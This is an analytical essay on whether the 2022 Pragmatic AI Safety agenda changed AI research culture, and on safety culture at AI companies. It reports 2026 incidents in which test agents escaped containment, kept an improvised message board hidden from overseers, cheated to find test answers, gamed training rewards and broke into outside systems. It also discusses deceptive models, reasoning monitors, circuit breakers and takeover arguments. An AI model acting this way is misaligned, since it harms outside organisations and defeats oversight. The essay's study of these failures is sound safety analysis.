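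None of these surveys asked about eye-rolling, but AI Impacts came close by asking how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59 percent said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and in 2023 55 percent did, a small change for such an eventful year. Many respondents may have been thinking of the public's ideas about killer robots rather than of colleagues who work on safety.

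The field may also have been less dismissive in 2022 than Hendrycks and Woodside thought. Grace and colleagues cite a survey from that year of researchers who study language, in which 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of 6,323 people took part, though, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. But academics in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* remember the suspicion well. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment very fringe, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares the suspicion to being wary of someone recruiting for a religion.

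Existential risk is still not most researchers' main worry about AI. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The person who sorted most of the answers by hand writes in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the worries were much more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests.

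This conflicts less with the AI Impacts figures than it seems to, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name deepfakes, which already exist, as the biggest worry. Tech Brew (2025) also reports that more of the London respondents opposed developing AI as fast as possible (four in ten) than favored it (29 percent). But a field in which 3 percent name existential risk first is far from the culture that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted.

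Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. A course like Intro to ML Safety could help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But if people don't read about safety because they have already decided it is silly, the course will mostly reach those who didn't need convincing.

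### How much research is about safety?

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2 percent of the AI research published between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over those years, but other AI research grew quickly too. If safety research kept growing at the same rate and all other AI research stopped growing, safety would still need more than eleven years to reach a third of the total. American institutions produced much more of the safety work than Chinese ones, although China publishes more AI research overall.

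These figures end just as the agenda begins, so they are only a baseline for judging its effect. The share has probably risen since, but it would have to rise enormously to meet Hendrycks's target of a third. Among the 19,874 published researchers on AI Impacts' last invitation list, a third would be about 6,600 people. About 350 people had used the center's computing cluster by the end of 2024. Even if all of them were on the list and had come to safety because of the cluster, they would make up less than 2 percent of it.

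The answer also depends on what counts as safety. ICLR, a top machine-learning conference, has a subject area that combines alignment and safety with fairness, privacy and other social questions. People who care only about extinction would object to counting every paper in it. Hendrycks, though, would have some reason to accept a broad count. He told readers of the Alignment Newsletter that the safety community would fail to grow if it ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people whose work was useful for both near-term and long-term concerns. He wanted it to welcome very competent researchers who did not post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism. By that standard, a good paper on making image classifiers harder to fool counts as safety research, regardless of its author's views on superintelligence.

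### Safety in name only

A broad count can still be too high, because some of the research it includes may only make AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and others, tests for this problem in benchmarks.

They started with the scores of dozens of language models on general tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Using principal component analysis, a way of compressing many related numbers into a few, they gave each model a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two orders. For *n* models without ties, the rank correlation is

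ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come in the same order on both lists except that the second and third swap places. Then Σ*d*² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Someone who knew only how capable those models were could predict their order on the safety benchmark almost perfectly.

Several well-known safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment that Hendrycks helped create. Benchmarks for social bias, for flattering the user and for resisting attempts to get around a model's safety training had much weaker or negative correlations with capability. The Center for AI Safety concluded that much existing "safety" work neither measures nor improves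 anything distinct from general capability.

Another of the center's benchmarks measures a way that safety gets worse with capability. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy Benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. A high score suggests that the model has knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and more capable models tend to have more of it. Researchers can use the questions to check whether they have removed this knowledge from a model, which ordinary progress in AI is unlikely to do for them.

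The correlations are useful for choosing benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence about what research achieves. Rich companies train the most capable models and also hire the most people to make them truthful. Truthfulness and capability would therefore rise together across models even if the work on truthfulness was essential and unrelated to capability. ρ also doesn't measure how much safety improves with each step in capability, which is *b* in the agenda's formula. A model could improve steadily on a truthfulness test and still be far from truthful enough to trust.

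A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark worthwhile. A test of whether a model prefers odd numbers would probably be unrelated to capability, but it would have no use. Researchers can therefore use the study's method to find benchmarks that may just reward better models, but they still have to argue that the rest measure something dangerous. The study also counts benchmarks rather than papers, so it can't show how much of that 2 percent was safety research in name only.

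The result is still awkward for the agenda, which relied on benchmarks to attract researchers. If the most popular safety benchmarks reward capability, researchers can join the field, win its prizes and do much the same work they would have done anyway.

### Who gets the credit?

AI researchers' concern about safety has probably grown since 2022, though less than the headlines suggest. Many other events in those years could also explain the growth, and people behind the agenda were involved in some of them.

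| Possible cause | From | Connection with the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and later models | November 2022 | None |
| Public warnings by leading scientists | Spring 2023 | The center organized the Statement on AI Risk |
| Government AI safety institutes | November 2023 | The center's sister organization lobbied for $10 million for the US institute |
| Hiring by AI companies | Throughout | The courses trained some possible recruits |
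| Incidents and warnings of 2026 | Summer 2026 | None evident |

The simplest explanation for researchers taking safety more seriously is that AI became more capable. In 2022, they had to imagine a system that could plan, write software and deceive people, but two years later anyone could try an early version of one. Transformer describes safety research as gaining ground while the idea that AI could transform society becomes more mainstream. Better models would have had this effect even if no one had offered prizes for papers on trojans.

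Warnings from leading scientists are harder to separate from the agenda. Hendrycks and Woodside had wanted more of the top researchers on their side, and by the summer of 2023 Hinton and Bengio were. Both said that the speed of recent progress had changed their minds, and interesting benchmarks don't seem to have been the reason. The center gave them and hundreds of others an easy way to voice their concern together, which probably made the subject more respectable. That autumn, researchers still gave AI Impacts almost the same answer about priorities as they had the year before.

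Jobs may do more than arguments to get researchers to work on safety. A doctoral student who sees AI companies and government institutes hiring people to test models has a good reason to learn how to do it. Hendrycks and Woodside had this incentive in mind, but most of the money for these jobs came from companies and governments that had their own reasons for spending it.

By September 2026, people inside AI companies were warning about the race to build AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the absurdity of racing ahead at all costs, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned rather than contribute to the race. That summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. A September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times'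 *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 55 percent of American adults thought slowing AI down would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. Any survey of researchers from that autumn, including the Cybernews one, will reflect all this, so we can't learn much from it about the effect of a course or workshop from 2022.

The effects that can be traced to the agenda are smaller and more technical. The Center for AI Safety's cluster supported 77 papers in 2024, a small part of what must be thousands of safety papers a year on a broad count. The center's researchers also developed circuit breakers, a method that interrupts a model when it starts to produce something dangerous. In a competition with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes, it took 20,000 attempts before anyone got past a model trained this way. People committed to the agenda built circuit breakers,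 though other groups might have come up with similar methods.

The X-Risk Sheet has spread less. Hendrycks and his collaborators attached one to some of their later papers, such as *Representation Engineering* (2023), but no major conference requires it. Citations of Hendrycks and Mazeika would be a poor measure of influence, because researchers can cite the paper's definition of existential risk without changing their work. A completed sheet from someone with no connection to the center would be better evidence, especially if that person changed the project after filling it in. It is equally hard to count graduates as successes without the comparison groups that Thomas-Walters found missing.

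The timing could still help show whether the agenda had an effect. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* named particular topics in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. If the agenda drew researchers in, the number of papers on those topics should have grown faster before ChatGPT's release than the number on similar topics the paper left out, such as other kinds of robustness. A difference that began before the paper, or only after November 2022, would be much harder to credit to Hendrycks.

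The evidence so far supports the claim that the agenda contributed to safety research, but not that it changed the field as a whole. Hendrycks, Woodside and their colleagues gave researchers tools, computing power and a public statement to sign. Without that help, some of the resulting work would probably have come later or not at all. They did not cause the large rise in support for safety research between 2016 and 2022, most of which seems to have come before their agenda existed. Improvements in AI are enough to explain the smaller rise in concern since then. The agenda may have added to that rise, but an effect as small as the center's own modelers assumed would not show up in any of these surveys.

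## What is known about safety culture inside the AI companies?

No leading AI company appears to have published a survey of its safety climate, so outsiders rely on headcounts, accounts from former employees, and what the companies disclose after something goes wrong. These disclosures became much more informative in 2026, when several companies found that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI had warnings and did not act on them. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also stopped valuable work because of safety problems, which suggests that they care about safety to some degree.

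### How many people work on safety?

The size of the safety team is one of the easier factors on Hendrycks and Woodside's list to measure, but the companies don't publish it. In March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) reported an estimate from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, that 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4 percent.

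Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. According to the full column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai counted people who keep models secure or protect users' mental health as well as those who work on alignment. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty programs, which pay for reports of flaws. That probably makes the estimate too high in places, though it is too low wherever employees do safety work but don't mention it online.

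OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but none would give her a better one. Anthropic, where Glass.ai had found 119 people, said that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". This is a reasonable objection, since an engineer who builds a monitoring system may do more for safety than someone with "safety" in their job title. But the claim is impossible to check. A separate safety team is also useful because people whose bonuses don't depend on a launch can more easily object to it.

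A narrower definition gives far smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the equivalent of 30 full-time technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Excluding the 119 people at Anthropic, Glass.ai's total is 254 for those two companies and xAI. Hiring between the two counts may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of who works on safety.

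The 373 people would meet Hendrycks's 30 percent rule of thumb only if the four companies had no more than

373 / 0.3 ≈ 1,240

research scientists, or about one employee in nine. If a third of the employees were research scientists, the share would be about 10 percent, and Glass.ai could have missed half of the safety staff without changing the conclusion. Even this is generous, because it treats all 373 as research scientists.

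The share of employees who work on safety is a poor measure to follow over time. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs grew from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions in about a year, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. A company hiring that many salespeople could double its safety team and the team's share could still fall. Computing power might be a more revealing measure, but promises about it have not always lasted. In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and said it would devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, but it dissolved the team within a year.

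Headcounts based on LinkedIn job titles also miss temporary shifts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, while product teams paused work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could go back. Companies also have commercial reasons to want good security, so this isn't purely a sacrifice for safety.

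### What people say when they leave

Public complaints about safety culture at OpenAI go back at least to May 2024, when Jan Leike, who had helped lead the Superalignment team, resigned. He wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a week. Those who left gave different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Zoë Hitzig thought OpenAI was putting users' engagement ahead of their welfare.

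The most detailed criticism of the culture came from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. On October 3 he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of it in his newsletter, thezvi.

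Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. Hendrycks and Woodside had recommended something very similar four years earlier, but Robinson's reasons were different because he worried less about existential risk than about more ordinary failures.

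Robinson blamed "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then improving the safeguards. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarizes his view that this makes regular failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he thinks he should have stayed to fight for change, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible.

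OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* in Mint reports that the company also pointed to its work with outside evaluators and better monitoring during training. None of this addresses Robinson's claim about hiring. In a company of thousands, there may be a few safety staff who have worked in aviation, nuclear power or a similar industry and whom he never met. The claim would be easy to test if OpenAI published how many such staff it has.

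Joshua Achiam, who was still at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He agreed that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI safety. But he said that OpenAI had outgrown methods that had worked for the models of 2025, and that every organization needed to improve. This is a milder criticism than saying the culture is broken, but it carries some weight because an employee has less to gain than an outside critic from admitting the problem in public.

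Former and current staff also disagree about iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, regrets helping to spread the idea. He objects to releasing products with known flaws when this teaches the company nothing new, though not to learning from real use. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that the practice had been a huge success, and that if it had now become too dangerous, the company had learned this by following it. Roon's defense works only as long as people can recover from each failure. Robinson cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, but slower product launches alone would not have prevented it, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

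People who resign in public are not a representative sample, since contented employees rarely do so. Robinson had also hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his own. Employees who stay aren't neutral either, because they may own valuable shares or fear for their jobs. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. Testimony like Robinson's is therefore good evidence for facts he was in a position to know, but weak evidence of how most of his colleagues felt.

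Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that this shows when he talks to its technical staff. He has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they think they are better at running things than their rivals. This evidence comes from one writer's conversations, and nobody has asked a random sample of employees at both companies the same questions.

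### Warnings that OpenAI missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

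| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about the agents; on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing |
| July 10–12 | The agents break into Hugging Face |
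| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates another alert and finds that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

The team that noticed the messages in May had seen the problem about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know about the message board or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, fixed it, and restarted the tests. On Leveson's diagram, this would be a missing arrow between two parts of the same company.

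The decision on June 27 was a different kind of mistake, because the staff on call had traced the alert to the agents and still saw no need to stop. Agents have cheated on tests before, and OpenAI mentions an example from a decade ago. The responders may have seen this as another familiar case, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged seals, but this is a guess, since we don't know what they said to one another.

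OpenAI also had safeguards that it didn't use in this test, including the protections on its public products. When it later ran similar tests with the usual ChatGPT software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Another unused safeguard was a set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which already covered most of OpenAI's internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved them with hindsight, so the July versions might have done worse.

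This example illustrates Hendrycks and Woodside's argument very well, because researchers had built technical methods that worked reasonably well, but the company had not decided to use them where they were needed. There were also technical causes. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for breaking out of their environments to get an answer. Better communication between teams might have stopped the agents sooner, but it would not have kept them from learning to cheat.

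The gap in safeguards extended beyond OpenAI. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that AI companies often run models internally without the safeguards that protect the public versions, and he thought this might have contributed to several of the year's incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

### The other companies look for themselves

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. The earliest case dated from April, and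 nobody noticed it for about three months.

Six runs out of 141,006 is roughly 1 in 23,500. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's scale that is

−log₁₀(6 / 141,006) ≈ 4.4

or more than four nines of reliability, and three organizations still got hacked. A fourth case came to light in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search had missed it, and the company then went through 481 million transcripts without finding any more. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real system during testing.

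Ranking companies by how many such incidents they have reported would be a mistake. As with injury records, a low count may only mean that a company discourages reports. Anthropic found its cases because it looked for them. A company that has disclosed none may have better containment or may not have searched.

Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence of culture than OpenAI's. OpenAI disclosed its part within a day of working it out, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so the story was going to come out in some form. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, because the two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. It described its approach as a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to punish. High-reliability organizations try to do the same, because people who expect punishment hide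 their mistakes.

The companies' responses were expensive. OpenAI, for example, paused one kind of training for the models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) assigned its Safety and Security Committee to oversee the investigation. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, responders should now pause the work unless they can quickly show that the alert was a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas NASA had put it on the engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger*.

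In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The first fixes may have failed, the company may have become quicker to stop, or both.

Anthropic had stopped work before any of this became public, without outside pressure. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Yet some human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the automated warnings about flawed environments, and the monitoring hardly covered tests that other companies ran, where the break-ins happened. A company with a fairly good safety culture can therefore still miss problems because it monitors the wrong places.

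### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, reportedly said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Leike complained in 2024 that OpenAI put products first, but in this case a safety finding stopped a product release. This is the best single piece of evidence that OpenAI's safety staff have some influence over releases.

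It came at an unusual time, though. OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, over which Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it and other states had told it to preserve documents. A deceptive model is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to be cautious. It also had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to release the next day, and it released a later version of Astra in November. A harder test would be a flaw that customers were unlikely to notice, found when OpenAI was under less scrutiny and faced a strong rival.

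### Can anyone require a good culture?

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter that applies to the most capable models. Under that chapter, companies that sign the code promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to give the people who manage severe risks enough resources. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Companies that do sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

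The code lists several signs that a company has such a culture. Leaders explain the company's safety rules to staff, and staff can challenge decisions. People who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives don't encourage recklessness. Employees use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. The company also reminds staff every year of its whistleblower policy and doesn't retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities. Anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

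These are examples, so a company can sign the code without running a survey, even though a survey would come closest to how other industries measure safety climate. Even with surveys, comparing whole companies would be difficult. With only nine, a correlation between climate and accidents would have to be stronger than about −0.67 to be statistically significant, and Beus and colleagues found a much weaker one. A company could learn more by comparing dozens of its own teams. If researchers on one team felt much less able to stop a test than those on another, managers could find out why before anything went wrong.

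California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars AI companies from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The employees must have good reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter.

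The protection is narrow. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In May, an engineer who had seen agents leaving each other notes might not have been covered, and could hardly have been sure of meeting that standard. Robinson's complaint about a general lack of care probably wouldn't meet it. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the warnings received. More warnings could mean that companies had become more dangerous or that employees had become less afraid to speak up.

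### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, grades companies on public evidence. In its summer 2026 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave these marks:

| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
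| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| Z.ai | F | D− |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Seven outside reviewers decided the grades using 37 indicators, only four of them on governance and accountability. They worked mostly from published policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also surveyed the companies, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Three of the four companies with an F for governance did not respond to the survey, so the grade partly measures how much a company is willing to tell outsiders.

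The index came out about two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. When it was published, OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for weeks and a Claude model had already broken into a real company's systems, but the reviewers had no way to know. Anthropic may well deserve its higher grade, but the index can't detect warnings that are never passed beyond one team.

Written policies can be an even weaker guide. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, one company scores 75 percent for having a "strong risk culture" because its framework mentions training, open discussion and making risk awareness part of daily work. A company could write this without having such a culture. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes that auditors also check whether a company actively looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident. They could take one worrying test result, trace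 who heard about it, and see what each person did. At OpenAI, this would have quickly led them from the May sighting to the people who never heard about it.

Audits of organizational safety are uncommon in AI, according to the consensus document from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. More than 100 experts from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, met there to agree on priorities for safety research. They judged that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. They also called for research into why companies fail to use the safeguards they have, a question on which OpenAI provided a case study two months later.

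The 2022 agenda has had little visible influence on any of these efforts. The EU code, SB 53 and the index's scorecard do not cite the essays, though Woodside's organization co-sponsored SB 53. Hendrycks contributed to the Singapore document, but its discussion of how organizations manage risk cites his 2024 textbook rather than the essays. The agenda's ideas overlap a good deal with those in these efforts, but most of them were already common in safety engineering.

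METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may produce the closest thing yet to an audit of safety culture. It has already worked with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate how OpenAI's models behaved in the July break-in. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine the incidents in Anthropic's own tests for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period in question. METR can also interview employees, including those with no plans to resign, and they have permission to share confidential information.

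## Would a good safety culture be enough for AI that exceeds human ability?

A good safety culture would probably not be enough for AI that exceeds human ability, though it is hard to see how a company could manage without one. Airlines and nuclear plants developed safe habits by investigating accidents. Their engineers understood the machines fairly well, and regulators could ground or close a careless operator. A company whose AI can outthink its own staff may have none of these advantages.

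### No second try

One reader of the third PAIS essay objected that safety engineers improve a system over many attempts, but a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, could kill everyone on the first failed attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for over two decades, made the same argument at length in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster published in June 2022.

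Yudkowsky argues that developers can experiment on weak systems as often as they like, but at some point they will run one that is able to overpower people. If its goals are wrong, nobody will be left to correct them. The methods that made the weak systems safe therefore have to work on the strong one too, in conditions nobody could test. He expects some problems to appear only in very capable systems, and others to return after developers seem to have fixed them. A system might also learn to behave well just to fool its developers. With no other information to go on, he guesses that this deception would appear about midway through the series of problems, so around half of the others would first appear after it.

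Another alignment researcher compares this to a fear that a bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists would learn little by setting off bombs a tenth as large, then a fifth as large, and so on.

In a brief answer, Hendrycks and Woodside accept that some failures are inevitable and impossible to predict, but deny that catastrophes are. They also quote a maxim that a complex system that works always grew out of a simpler one that worked, which is a reason to make today's AI safe first. But another of their maxims, that a large system doesn't behave like a small one, gives Yudkowsky some support. For example, deception gains a weak system nothing but may benefit a stronger one.

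Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, gave a fuller reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn beforehand by deliberately producing small versions of the failures they fear, including deception. He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready to take over, because training favors systems that do impressive things. He expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before anyone has one that can design dangerous new technology.

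Christiano worries that nothing forces developers to use what they learn, since they can sell valuable products without solving alignment. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one much less. If he is right, the objection partly supports PAIS. A company that can't wait to learn from a disaster has to act on small warnings, and whether it does depends largely on its culture.

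The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning of this sort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a swarm of agents with similar goals and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet. He wanted every leading AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it, much as airlines study one another's near misses. OpenAI, though, had missed its own earlier warnings. Near misses also teach people most about systems that fail openly. The agents at Hugging Face left plenty of traces, but an AI that was good at deception might provide no near misses.

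### How reliable is reliable enough?

In most industries, people can at some point stop adding nines of reliability and accept the remaining risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for two reasons that existential risk has no such point.

Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. A fuller version of the Pragmatic AI Safety risk equation divides the other terms by people's ability to cope. After a chemical leak, a town can evacuate and doctors can treat the injured. If people lose control of a powerful AI, their ability to cope may be zero, in which case the risk has no upper limit.

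The other reason is that each extra nine of reliability keeps its value. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, an extra nine cuts that chance to a tenth, which makes the average time until a catastrophe ten times longer.

| Yearly reliability | Nines | Average wait for a catastrophe | Chance of getting through a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 100 years | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 years | 90% |
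| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 years | 99% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 years | 99.9% |

The returns diminish in the last column but not in the third. Over a century, the third nine adds about 54 percentage points to the chance of survival, while the fifth adds less than one. The returns stay high only for someone who cares a great deal about people thousands of years from now, and only if there is no other comparable danger. If pandemics, say, had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilization each year, moving AI from three nines to four would raise the average wait for a catastrophe from 500 years to about 910, which is less than double.

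Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that zero risk is impossible, so somebody has to decide when a system is safe enough to run. Their argument is a good reason to demand far more nines of reliability than usual, but a company can't use it to work out how many are enough.

Proving that a system has them is harder still. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a company needs about

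3 / 0.0001 = 30,000

trials in a row without a failure. It could run that many in an afternoon, but only where a failure would be harmless, and Yudkowsky's point is that the system may behave differently where it wouldn't be.

### When nobody knows how

A good safety culture can't make up for knowledge that nobody has. In 1954, two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight because of metal fatigue in their pressurized cabins. Their makers had badly underestimated the fatigue, and more conscientious staff would not have helped much until somebody discovered the problem.

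David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI mainly to protest its culture, thinks AI has the same difficulty. In an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, Robinson called alignment a science problem rather than an engineering problem, because "we don't know how" to do it. He wanted companies to hire safety experts from other industries, but he also wanted new science before they build significantly more capable systems, so that the models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

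Mowshowitz agreed with both demands. He argued that the culture Robinson wanted would suit ordinary hazards and that AI companies had needed it six months earlier. But he thought they would need something more for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He attributes to Amodei an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which a well-run and moderately cautious company can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but thinks Amodei simply asserts that this will continue. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Amodei would realize this in time. The criticism is fair, and Anthropic could answer it by publishing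 which test results would make it stop.

Greater intelligence is also a problem for Leveson's diagram, in which each layer of an organization controls the one below. The reader who raised the problem of a second try also asked why such a theory should apply to something smarter than the people in charge. A manager can supervise an engineer who knows more than she does, partly because she understands roughly what engineers want and how they cut corners. A superhuman AI in the bottom layer might understand the people above it better than they understand it. Hendrycks and Woodside partly anticipated this: they thought AI might move too fast for people to monitor, and suggested that other AI systems might have to do it. But then somebody has to know how to make those systems trustworthy, and the science for that is still missing.

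Defenders of safety culture can reply that it determines what a company does with the knowledge it has. At a company with a poor culture, managers may release a model despite a flaw their staff have found, or reject a safety method because it is expensive. Hendrycks and Woodside never claimed that culture was sufficient, since the multiplicative model treats it as one factor among several. But they rank it first on Leveson's authority, and her experience comes from industries that mostly knew how to build a safe machine. If nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, knowledge may be the weakest factor for AI, and their ranking would not apply.

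A good culture has one other use when knowledge is missing, which is that the company can decide not to build the thing yet.

### What Yudkowsky would want from an organization

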